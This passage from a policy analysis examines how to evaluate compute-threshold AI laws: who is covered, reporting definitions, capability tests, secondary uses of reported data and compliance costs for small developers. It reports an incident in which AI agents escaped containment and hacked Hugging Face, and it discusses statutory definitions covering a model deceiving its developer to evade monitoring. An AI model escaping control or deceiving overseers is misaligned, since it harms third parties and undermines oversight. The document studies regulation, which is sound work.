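The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies that the June proposal would reach. That list looks incomplete. Nvidia had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and it sells far more than $500 million of AI chips a year. The framework does not define "AI-derived revenue", so those sales may not count, but Nvidia would probably qualify on research spending anyway. ByteDance and Huawei are also plausible candidates if the law reaches foreign developers. An evaluator should therefore start from a list of perhaps eight companies, so that identifying these three later is not mistaken for growth in the number of companies covered.

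Anthropic's more important premise is that large companies are the ones to worry about. The framework treats this premise as temporary. It says the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It also recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. Such a review could narrow the rule as well as widen it, so an evaluator should record the review in the baseline as planned adaptation.

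Other federal proposals also use size tests. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, keeps the 10^26 threshold but adds revenue tests. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains that a company would need more than $50 million in gross revenue to be a frontier developer and more than $500 million to be a large one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the $50 million floor as a departure from the state laws. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves its outside assessments for "very large" frontier developers. Anyone who compares these proposals by compute threshold alone will misjudge how many small companies each would cover.

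### The Hugging Face incident

A rule can also miss an event it seems designed to cover. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a repository of AI models. California's authorities said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

"Reporting threshold" could be misread as the compute threshold. An incident is reportable under SB 53 only if it involves a model above the compute threshold and fits the definition of a critical safety incident.

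The definition has four branches:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The statute reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
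- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A break-in at a software company would not ordinarily satisfy any of the first three. Only the fourth has much chance of applying, because it requires no injury. Agents that escape containment may have got around their developer's controls, but the state would also have to find that they deceived the developer and that catastrophic risk materially increased.

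The definition is therefore enough to explain the outcome, and the state's statement is most naturally read as referring to it. The definition would have excluded the incident even if the model had been trained with 10^27 operations. The compute threshold may also have excluded it. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 had no OpenAI model above 10^26 operations, but OpenAI has released several generations of models since, and their training compute is not public. An evaluator should record the definition as a cause and the compute threshold as a possible second cause.

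The history of the law supports this reading. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said after the hack that Governor Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill. SB 1047 had the same threshold of 10^26 operations, plus a minimum training cost of $100 million. If the compute threshold had been the only obstacle, the earlier bill would have had the same problem. But SB 1047 defined a safety incident more broadly, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, provided this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

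Lowering the compute threshold would not have been enough. Anthropic's June framework sets a threshold ten times lower than California's and drops the injury requirement for the theft of a model's weights. But it keeps that requirement for loss of control, and it covers weight theft only when the weights belong to the covered model, so a hack of someone else's systems would probably still go unreported. The October draft seems to go further. Hashim, who otherwise considers the draft a step backwards, credits it with a way to handle containment failures.

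Whether this was under-inclusion depends on which events the legislature wanted reported. The fourth branch covers warning signs that have not hurt anyone, and an agent that escapes and attacks another company looks like one. That counts against the argument that SB 53 is about catastrophes and the hack was not one. The better conclusion is that the law missed an event close to its purpose, while still covering OpenAI as a developer if one of its training runs was large enough.

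An evaluator can test each reporting condition separately. Suppose researchers identify 12 serious incidents within a law's purpose, but developers had to report only 3. Of the other 9 incidents, 2 failed only the compute test, 5 failed only the incident definition and 2 failed both. Lowering the compute threshold alone would bring in 2 incidents, rewriting the definition alone would bring in 5, and the last 2 would require both changes. If a legislature only lowered the threshold, it would add many developers to the rule but cover less than a quarter of the missed incidents.

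### Capability checks

Compute still has a role as the first filter. In its comments on California's expert report, LawAI, a legal research group, calls capability evaluations a particularly promising complement to compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to add other metrics as the technology changes. A retrospective evaluator uses capability checks to find out whether the compute filter still selects the right models.

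The simplest check is to score models above and below the compute threshold on a common capability scale, such as the one described by Ho and colleagues. Suppose an evaluator scores 30 recent models, of which 18 are above the threshold, and the rule is meant to cover the 10 most capable. If 7 of those 10 are above the threshold, the rule misses 3 of 10 (30%), and 11 of the 18 models it covers (61%) are outside its purpose. Repeating the check every year shows whether compute is becoming a worse filter. Reporting the best score below the threshold next to the best score overall also helps, since a small gap means that the threshold no longer separates leading models from the rest.

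A model with a mediocre score on a general scale might still be unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, so the evaluator should also test for the specific abilities that the rule is concerned with. Anthropic's framework lists four areas: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. Testers should give small models the tools and computing time that a determined user would, because a short test of the bare model will underestimate what it can do.

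These tests also let the evaluator estimate e for a specific ability instead of borrowing the general figure. The method is to find the cheapest model that passes the test at two dates:

e = (compute at first date / compute at second date)^(1/years between them)

If the passing model trained with the least compute took 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025 and 4 × 10^24 two years later, the ratio is 20 and e is about 4.5. Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the calculation. It lets a developer build a capable model with little compute because another developer has already done the large training run. The evaluator should calculate e both with and without the stronger model's compute. The figure without it shows how little compute a small company needs to get the ability today, and the figure with it shows whether the underlying methods have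 improved.

Pretraining loss is another candidate. Kaplan points out that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their ability to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in capability. Compute thresholds that count only the pretraining run have the same weakness.

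Capability tests have problems of their own. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure", based on tests of public models. The strongest models inside companies are even harder for outsiders to assess. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they relied on redacted material, though much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

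A reviewer of a compute rule will face the same difficulty, usually with less access. The law could help by letting the reviewer see unredacted reports and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified, as Anthropic's framework proposes for independent evaluators. Developers can also release more themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents and how it divides its compute. These measures would help an evaluator notice a company whose models are improving quickly without larger training runs, but they come from the company under review, so outside checks matter.

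### When small developers can build dangerous models

Legislators promised to cover dangerous models and to leave small developers alone. Both promises are easy to keep while only a few large companies can build such models, but rising efficiency eventually lets small developers build them too, and then the promises conflict.

The table follows a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start. It assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year and that a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, starting from the same Grok 4 price.

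| Years later | Compute needed (FLOP) | Cost of the training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | $98 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $11 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.2 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $140,000 |

By the second year, a training run that produces the same capability falls below every threshold in the American laws and proposals, and a small company can afford it. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the run costs about $1.1 million after three years, so the slower rate delays this outcome by about a year.

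Dangerous abilities will probably spread more slowly than the table suggests. Its costs leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Leading developers also keep many of their best methods secret, and a startup cannot use efficiency gains it does not know about. Distillation and published research, however, speed up the spread. The same ability may also be less dangerous by the time it is cheap, which is another reason for patience. If the largest developers reach it first, software companies have a year or two to find and fix the flaws it exposes. That helps much more with hacking than with biological weapons, because people cannot fix weaknesses in their immune systems the way companies fix software.

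If small developers do reach a dangerous level of capability, raising the compute threshold to limit the number of covered models will make the rule miss more of the models it was written for. Lowering the threshold will cover them, but also many harmless models that used as much compute. Capability tests would better separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones, but someone would first have to test the small developers' models, which would burden companies that the legislature promised to spare.

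Rules for developers may be only part of the answer. The second half of Anthropic's framework calls for public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". Such measures work even if nobody knows who trained the model. But they take a long time to build, so a legislature that plans to rely on them has to start well before the capability becomes cheap to develop.

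The most useful date for an evaluator to establish is when a model from a small developer outside the rule first passes a test for a dangerous ability that the rule was meant to address. Before then, a demand to extend the rule to small companies rests on a forecast. Afterwards, a short list of covered entities is no longer evidence that the rule is working, and the legislature has to choose between keeping its promise to spare small developers and keeping its promise to address the danger. California's findings leave that choice to later legislation. If an agency made the choice by reinterpreting "frontier", that would be scope creep even if the danger were real.

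## Secondary uses of collected data

A compute rule can cover the same ten companies for years while officials use the data those companies report for more and more purposes. This secondary use does not show up in the count of covered companies or the threshold distance, so an evaluator has to measure it separately, mostly from agencies' records of their own behaviour.

### What compute regimes collect

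California and the EU already require reports of serious incidents, and the European Commission receives notices about systemic-risk models. The other items in the table come mainly from American proposals.

| Information | Who holds it, or would | What else it could serve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training-run notices | European Commission; US Commerce Department | Industrial policy, merger review, trade enforcement |
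| Cluster sizes | US Commerce Department | Electricity planning, property tax |
| Cloud customers' identities | Cloud providers, which would report some foreign customers to Commerce | Trade enforcement, policing, immigration control |
| Workload logs | AI companies, with access for an outside auditor | Policing of users, copyright lawsuits, immigration checks on staff |
| Incident reports | State agencies such as California's Office of Emergency Services; European Commission | Criminal investigations, damages claims, government purchasing |
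| Chip locations | Owners and exporters of chips; Commerce, through cluster reports | Trade enforcement, property tax |

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed the most detailed American plan for training-run notices (Federal Register, 2024) to carry out Executive Order 14110. Each quarter, companies above the order's thresholds would have reported the large training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have asked them about security, ownership of model weights and safety tests. The list of topics was open-ended and included any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

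BIS justified the plan by the needs of the defence industry. It wanted to know how many American companies could build advanced models, partly so that the government could decide whether to stimulate their development. Industrial policy was therefore part of the original purpose. California legislators wanted to alert the public to catastrophic risks, so using the same facts to award subsidies there would be a secondary use. The evaluator has to look up the purpose of each rule, because the type of data alone does not show whether a use is secondary.

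Cluster reports would also have given each cluster's location. Other proposals apply to individual chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several, including chip registries and meters that would count a chip's operations. Customs officers could use a registry to look for smuggled chips, and a county could use it to find equipment to tax.

### Cloud customer identification

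The Commerce Department has proposed that cloud providers identify their customers, as banks must. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American providers to collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses used to reach the account. For a company's account, they would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. Providers would have to verify only foreign customers, but they would need everyone's basic details to tell who was foreign.

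The scheme began as a measure against hacking. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. In January 2021, an executive order directed Commerce to propose identity checks. Order 14110 extended the scheme to AI in 2023. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would report the customer's details and the training run to Commerce. Commerce would decide which models counted and update the technical conditions through interpretive rules.

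BIS estimated that the scheme would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers, depending mainly on how many telecommunications resellers also resell cloud services. That range does not include the customers those providers would keep records on.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule would harm users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to hold back the AI reports until allied countries agreed to similar rules. Their position treats the two purposes as separable. An evaluator should do the same, and record one baseline for catching hackers and another for monitoring AI training.

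In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that cloud providers already collect data on customers and their workloads for billing, marketing and improving their services. They propose that providers also keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. They suggest the records could support national statistics on computing and estimates of AI's environmental impact, among other uses. They would also extend identity checks to domestic customers whose computing reaches frontier levels. They want all of this to protect privacy, for example by keeping only high-level data.

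Even high-level data can mislead someone who reuses it. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each type correctly. It flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so 84% of the flagged jobs are not AI training. That may be acceptable if the provider only makes a follow-up call. But a flag would be a poor basis for a police search or a visa decision, and the agency using it might not know the error rate.

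### Workload logs

A workload log lists the jobs a company's chips have run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose using such logs to check whether AI companies are really slowing down their work on more capable models. Each company would classify its computing as capabilities work or something else and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify them.

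The public would see only percentages, but the underlying database would list the person responsible, the code and the datasets for each research job. For each customer request, it would include the access key or login, and a transcript unless the company had agreed not to retain the customer's data. Police could want the transcripts, and copyright holders could want the lists of datasets. An immigration agency could use the names to see what a foreign researcher had worked on.

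Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the totals in their SB 53 safety frameworks, then move them to a channel with stronger penalties for misreporting, such as financial disclosures. That would involve financial regulators, who mainly care whether investors have been misled. If these regulators asked for the logs behind the totals, they could also use records meant to verify a slowdown for securities enforcement.

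### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is the principle that whoever collects information should state the purpose in advance and not use the information in ways incompatible with it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies this principle to personal data. Whether a new use is compatible depends on factors such as the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the people concerned. The GDPR does not protect facts about companies, such as the size of a cluster, so protection for those facts depends on the confidentiality rules in each compute law.

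American federal law has a weaker limit on secondary uses. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency share personal records for a "routine use" that is compatible with the purpose of collection, if the agency has published a description of that use. But the act protects only citizens and permanent residents. Cloud customer identification focuses on foreigners, so the act would not protect most of the people whose identities providers verified.

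Reusing data doesn't require collecting it again, so secondary use can grow while the threshold and the number of covered firms stay fixed. Suppose ten firms each file four notices a year, and a safety agency consults the notices 200 times in the first year, always for safety. In the fifth year the same firms still file 40 notices, but six agencies consult the notices 1,500 times, and only 500 of those consultations concern safety. Secondary use has risen from zero to two-thirds of consultations. If nobody has deleted any notices, the agencies also have 200 to search, compared with 40 at the end of the first year.

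### Compatible, newly authorised and unauthorised uses

Some uses that legislators did not list are still compatible with the law's purpose. For example, California's emergency office might send the state health department a report about a model that had helped someone make a pathogen. A newly authorised use goes beyond the original purpose, but someone with the power to permit it has done so. For instance, a statute could let tax officials consult cluster reports. An unauthorised use has no such permission, as when an employee looks up a former partner's cloud account.

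If two agencies authorise a new use of the data in a memorandum they never publish, that use is scope creep, even if each agency has the legal power to sign. An unauthorised use is primarily a breach by the person responsible, and an evaluator can learn little about the rule from a single breach. Repeated breaches are also scope creep if managers know about them and let them continue, because the data has then acquired a new purpose in practice.

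Agencies have a reason to describe every use as compatible with the original purpose, and almost any use of a register of cloud customers serves "national security" in some sense. The evaluator should therefore judge compatibility against the most specific purpose in the baseline, such as tracing hackers who rent American servers.

Trade enforcement is a good test of these categories because a new export rule calls for some of the same facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, among others, to check whether companies or people from China and other countries under a US arms embargo own or control their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies once a data centre gives companies headquartered in those countries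 more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Order 14110.

Checking ownership for export control is the original purpose of the 2026 rule. If the 2024 customer identification scheme were in force, using its files for the same checks would be a new purpose for data that providers had collected to stop hackers. BIS calls the 2026 control "a logical extension of existing controls". It published the change and its reasons, so this is open expansion, although the rule took effect on November 19, 2026, two months before the public comment period ends on January 19, 2027. The law firm adds that the rule contains contestable claims about the legality of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. Old customer files could therefore become evidence in cases that nobody expected when providers created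 the files.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This gives an evaluator a reason to ask whether either body can see customers' data, though it does not show that they can.

### The six measures

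The evaluator records each of these measures when the rule is adopted and again at every review.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agencies with access | Every body that can open the records, and how many of its staff can | An agency may have access and never use it |
| Accesses by recorded purpose | Each search or opened file, with the reason given | Staff may choose a vague or false reason |
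| New sharing agreements | All agreements since the baseline, including unpublished ones | One agreement may cover a single file and another the whole register |
| Amendments to permitted uses | Changes to statutes, regulations and guidance | New guidance can widen a use while the regulation stays the same |
| Onward disclosures | Records that a recipient passes to someone else | The first agency may never hear of them |
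| Records kept past their deadline | Files that the holder should have deleted | Some laws set a minimum period and no deadline |

The evaluator should report both the total number of accesses and the share made outside the data's original purpose. The share is more informative about secondary use, because the total can rise when a year with more incidents produces more legitimate searches.

The last measure works only if a deadline exists. The 2024 customer identification proposal would make providers keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account, so that law enforcement could obtain them if it suspected malicious activity. The two years would never start for an account in constant use. They are also a minimum, so a provider could keep the records for ten years without breaking the rule. BIS did, however, ask whether it should require secure deletion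 for accounts that turned out to belong only to Americans.

Ending a programme also does not delete its data. In January 2024, before proposing quarterly notices, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models covered by Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order a year later. An evaluator should find out whether BIS still has the answers, who has read them since and for what purpose.

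### When the logs have gaps

Staff do not always record why they opened a file. Suppose the logs for a register show 1,000 accesses in a year, and 900 have a recorded purpose. Of those 900, 45 were for something other than the original purpose. If all 100 accesses with no recorded purpose were within the original purpose, the true share of outside uses is 45/1,000, or 4.5%. If none were, it is 145/1,000, or 14.5%.

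More generally, let N be the number of accesses, R the number with a recorded purpose and B the number of those outside the original purpose. Then

B/N ≤ true share ≤ (B + N − R)/N

The two bounds differ by (N − R)/N, the share of accesses without a recorded purpose. Here the difference is 10 percentage points, more than twice the lower bound.

Excluding the 100 unexplained accesses gives a rate of 45/900, or 5%, which is accurate only if those accesses resemble the other 900. They may not, because people who misuse a register have a good reason to leave the purpose blank.

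The evaluator can narrow the range by tracing some of the missing purposes through case files or interviews. If the evaluator traces 20 of the 100 accesses and finds that 6 were outside the original purpose, the bounds become 5.1% and 13.1%. If those 20 were a random sample, the best estimate is that 30 of the 100 were outside the original purpose, which gives an overall share of 7.5%. A sample of 20 is small, though, so the evaluator should still publish the bounds.

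Missing purpose records make trends especially hard to establish. Suppose that in the following year 950 of 1,000 accesses have a recorded purpose, and 90 of those fall outside the original one. The true share is then between 9% and 14%. The recorded number has doubled, but the true share could have risen from 4.5% to 14% or fallen from 14.5% to 9%. The evaluator could be certain of an increase only if the lower bound for the later year were above 14.5%.

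These bounds depend on the recorded purposes being true and on the log including every access. But if an agency downloads the whole register, the log shows one access and omits all later searches of the agency's own copy. The evaluator should therefore count the records that left the system as well as the accesses.

### What the laws and proposals allow

The table compares the main terms as of December 5, 2026.

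| Regime | Confidentiality | Sharing | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and employees' reports are exempt from the public records law | Incident and employees' reports may go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies | In force |
| EU AI Act | Authorities must protect trade secrets, request only necessary data and delete it when they no longer need it for its purpose | EU and national authorities may exchange information; foreign regulators may receive it under confidentiality arrangements | In force |
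| US cloud customer identification | Providers would limit access to those who need to know | Providers could share threat information with each other, industry groups and the government | Proposed January 2024 |
| US training-run and cluster reporting | The Defense Production Act forbids disclosure unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence | BIS would use a survey programme that it runs at other agencies' request | Proposed September 2024; order behind it revoked |

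California's act protects developers' reports from the public more carefully than from other parts of government. Before passing on an incident report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the act does not say what recipients may use the report for. Summaries of internal-use risks have stronger protection, because they are not on the list of documents officials may pass on and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

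From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The statute does not require the office to state how many incident reports it passed on, or to whom. An evaluator would need this information to measure onward disclosures, so the office should start logging them now, while there are few reports to enter.

The EU has the clearest purpose limitation of the four, because Article 78 of the AI Act ties deletion to the purpose for which an authority obtained the data. One exception is that the article preserves duties to provide information under criminal law, so a prosecutor could still obtain a developer's incident report. An evaluator should count such disclosures separately, because the law allowed them from the beginning.

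The proposal for training-run reports lets the President permit disclosure on grounds of national defence. Because national defence is also the justification for collecting the data, this exception could matter more than the rule against disclosure. The survey programme that BIS planned to use already works for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies, and it tailors some survey questions to the partner agency's needs. The baseline would therefore have included use by several agencies. A reviewer would look for use by agencies outside that group, or for questions unrelated to defence.

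Neither American proposal is known to have become a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists both as not enacted. Its entry for the customer identification rule, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, is based on a copy from March 2025, and its entry for the reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, is based on one from November 2024. The reporting rule lost its basis when Order 14110 was revoked, but most of the customer identification rule rests on the separate order of January 2021. In March, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) still described foreign hacking as an unusual and extraordinary threat and listed the 2021 order among the steps taken against it. Commerce could therefore return to customer identification without a new AI law.

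### Local councils and communications data in Britain

British public bodies have long used records that private companies held for other reasons. One example is communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and how, but not what they said. Telephone companies kept much of it for billing, just as cloud providers keep usage records. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) set out which authorities could obtain it and for what purposes. Parliament added local councils through an order in 2003 and limited their use of it to preventing or detecting crime and disorder.

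In the report for 2012, the Interception of Communications Commissioner, who inspected the use of these powers, counted more than 400 councils with access to some types of communications data. Most made little use of it. For 2011, the Commissioner reported that 141 councils had made 2,130 requests, up from 134 councils and 1,809 requests the year before. The councils' requests made up 0.4% of all requests by public authorities, and nine in ten were for subscriber data, meaning a name and address. Of the councils that used the power, 58% made fewer than ten requests.

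The number of agencies with access and the number of accesses both matter, because the first measures how many organisations could misuse the data and the second measures how much they used it. An evaluator who counted only agencies would have reported that the scheme had gained over 400 users, while one who counted only accesses would have found almost no change.

Local Government Lawyer's *Report praises council use of communications data for investigations* describes a commissioner's finding that, contrary to press reports, councils were not using communications data to investigate dog fouling or littering. Trading standards officers typically used it to find people who cheated consumers or sold counterfeit goods. RIPA gave councils a separate power to carry out covert surveillance, and an evaluator who confused the two powers could easily blame one for complaints about the other.

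Parliament restricted the councils anyway. From November 2012, almost nine years after councils gained access, the Protection of Freedoms Act required a magistrate to approve each council request for communications data. Rules made in 2018 reserved the more revealing types of data, such as call records, for serious crime. An independent body, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, later took over approving requests, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner covered its work in the report for 2019.

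Councils' use of communications data powers fell after magistrates became involved. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities making little use of communications data powers*, councils accounted for 0.3% of 514,608 notices and authorisations in 2013, and 132 councils used the power. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2015) listed 95 for 2014. The extra step probably discouraged some requests, but these figures cannot show how much of the fall it caused and how much came from smaller budgets or fewer cases.

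The official figures are also inconsistent. The Interception of Communications Commissioner reported that 121 councils had never used the power for 2013, and 172 a year later. Among the same councils, that number cannot rise. The lists grew by only two councils, from 425 to 427, so at least 49 councils must have changed their answer, perhaps because they no longer had old records or interpreted the question differently.

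In the report for 2013, the Interception of Communications Commissioner called the unreliability and inadequacy of the statistical requirements "a significant problem", in a passage about counting applications, items of data and purposes. Telephone companies' own figures could not replace the official statistics because they used different counting rules. Later totals are not comparable either. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* gives just under 360,000 authorisations for 2023, against an earlier total of 514,608, but the 2023 figure covers all investigatory powers and counts them differently. A compute regime should define what counts as one access, and set a list of purposes, before anyone uses the data.

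### When sharing is efficient and lawful

Officials can reasonably argue that agencies should share data. If three agencies need to know where large clusters are, one report is less work for everyone than three, and developers would quickly complain about duplicate forms. SB 53 tries to avoid duplication by letting the state's emergency office accept incident reporting under an equivalent federal standard. Sharing can also prevent harm. If California learned that a model had deceived its developer in a dangerous way, there would be no good reason to keep this from federal experts just because they worked for a different government.

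Secondary use is still worth measuring. The six measures do not treat every new use as wrong, and many new uses will be compatible or openly authorised. Legality is a weak test on its own, because an agency may have a general sharing power that legislators never expected it to use for this data.

A useful test of a data-sharing agreement is whether the recipient could have obtained the same information directly, and under what conditions. A tax authority that could already demand a list of a company's equipment mostly saves time by getting it from the Commerce Department. But if police would need a warrant to get a customer's transcripts from an AI company, getting them from an auditor's files without one removes a protection. An evaluator can apply this test to each new agreement and report how many replaced a stricter procedure.

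Sharing data can also reduce how much information agencies receive. California encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but does not require it. A developer that sees such reports used in lawsuits or criminal cases will probably stop sending them. The evaluator should compare the number of voluntary reports before and after each new sharing agreement, since a sharp fall would mean that the new use was depriving the regulator of information it needed for the original one.

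## Compliance costs borne by small developers

California's legislators said that SB 53 should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. To check whether it does, an evaluator has to measure what small developers spend because of the rule, including developers who turn out to have no duties under it. Even if the rule covers very few companies, it could burden small ones, for example if hundreds of start-ups paid lawyers to confirm that it did not apply to them.

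### Who counts as small

How much of the compliance cost falls on small developers depends heavily on the definition of "small". The 2024 American proposal for training-run reports, published in the Federal Register, used small-business limits of up to $47 million in revenue and 1,500 employees. The EU's general definition of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) requires fewer than 250 staff and sets financial limits. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so some sizeable companies face only the lighter ones. None of these tests considers a developer's training budget, although that is closest to what a compute threshold measures.

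Suppose a rule imposes the following yearly costs on four developers.

| Developer | Revenue | Staff | Training budget | Compliance cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up | $5 million | 30 | $15 million | $300,000 |
| Investor-funded laboratory | $20 million | 400 | $400 million | $2 million |
| Software company | $300 million | 2,000 | $2 million | $100,000 |
| University group | None | 12 | $200,000 | $40,000 |

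The average compliance cost for small developers depends on how "small" is defined. If it means revenue below $47 million, the group includes the start-up, the laboratory and the university group, and the average is $780,000. If it means fewer than 250 staff, the laboratory is excluded and the average falls to $170,000. If it means a training budget of at most $10 million, only the software company and the university group qualify, and the average is $70,000.

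Most of the difference comes from the laboratory, which has little revenue but which few people would have in mind when they worry about burdens on small developers. An evaluator should fix the definition of a small developer in the baseline, report results under all three tests, and give the median as well as the average. Following the same firms over time also helps. Otherwise, when a start-up outgrows the definition, its costs drop out of the total and the burden on small firms seems to fall.

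### The standard cost model

Governments usually estimate the cost of paperwork with the standard cost model:

annual cost = hours per report × hourly cost × reports per year × number of firms

If a report takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, and 15 firms each file four a year, the annual cost is $240,000, or $16,000 per firm.

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) applied the model to the European Commission's planned AI Act. They listed the tasks that five requirements would create for one AI product, such as checking data and holding internal meetings, and assigned minutes to each. The tasks came to 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. They then added €18,300 for extra data, security testing and a fifth of an employee's time, which brought the cost to €29,277. An evaluator who counted only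 the listed tasks would miss more than 60% of that cost.

The result is also sensitive to the hourly rate. AI engineers and specialist lawyers usually cost far more than €32 an hour. At €100, the same 343 hours would cost about €34,300, bringing the total to €52,600. The burden would rise from 17% to 31% of the €170,000 value of the study's reference product.

A good estimate also subtracts the cost of work that a firm would do without the rule. This tends to lower the estimate more for large developers. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that Anthropic wrote in support of the bill, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. A requirement to write a safety framework might add little to the costs of a company that already has one, while a newcomer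 would have to write one from scratch.

Many compliance costs are fixed. A legal opinion or a reporting system costs about the same whether the developer has ten customers or ten million. If a rule costs every developer $500,000 a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 10% for one with $5 million. The smaller company might have to give up several engineers to pay for it.

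The economists Trebbi and Zhang found that regulatory costs equaled between 1.34% and 3.33% of the average American firm's wage bill from 2002 to 2014. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 40% higher than at small or large firms. One plausible explanation is that many rules exempt small firms, while large ones spread fixed costs over more workers. If so, a compute rule may cost the most, relative to size, for medium-sized developers that have just lost an exemption, and an evaluator who compared only start-ups with the largest developers would miss this.

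### Costs outside the formula

The standard cost model was designed to measure the cost of complying. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* warns that an analysis limited to this cost misses disproportionate effects on SMEs, costs that companies pass on to consumers, and market uncertainty. For a compute rule, at least three other costs need separate estimates.

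The first cost is finding out whether the rule applies. A developer training at 10^22 FLOP can ignore a 10^26 threshold, but one planning 8 × 10^25 has to work out whether synthetic data and later fine-tuning will push it over the threshold. A company modifying someone else's model under the EU rules may need to estimate how much compute the original developer used. Suppose 200 firms each spend $10,000 checking whether they are covered, and ten of them turn out to have duties that cost $150,000 each. Checking then costs $2 million in total, more than the $1.5 million spent on compliance. The 190 firms without duties pay $1.9 million of the checking costs but will never appear on a regulator's list, so the evaluator has to survey firms below the threshold as well as those above it.

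Small firms can also pay for other companies' duties. A cloud provider might raise its prices to cover customer checks, or a large customer might demand a safety report from every supplier. Renda and colleagues assumed that developers would pass on their costs until developers, the companies using their systems and end users each bore a third. That was a simplifying assumption. The real split would depend on bargaining power, and a start-up renting chips from one of five large providers usually has little. The evaluator must also avoid counting the same money twice. If a provider spends $1 million on compliance and recovers $600,000 through higher prices, the total cost is still $1 million, and customers have paid $600,000 of it.

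Finally, some developers change their plans to stay outside the rule. They might train a smaller model than they wanted, delay a release, or keep a product out of one country. These losses don't appear on timesheets, because the main one is a better model the developer never built.

### Models that cluster below a threshold

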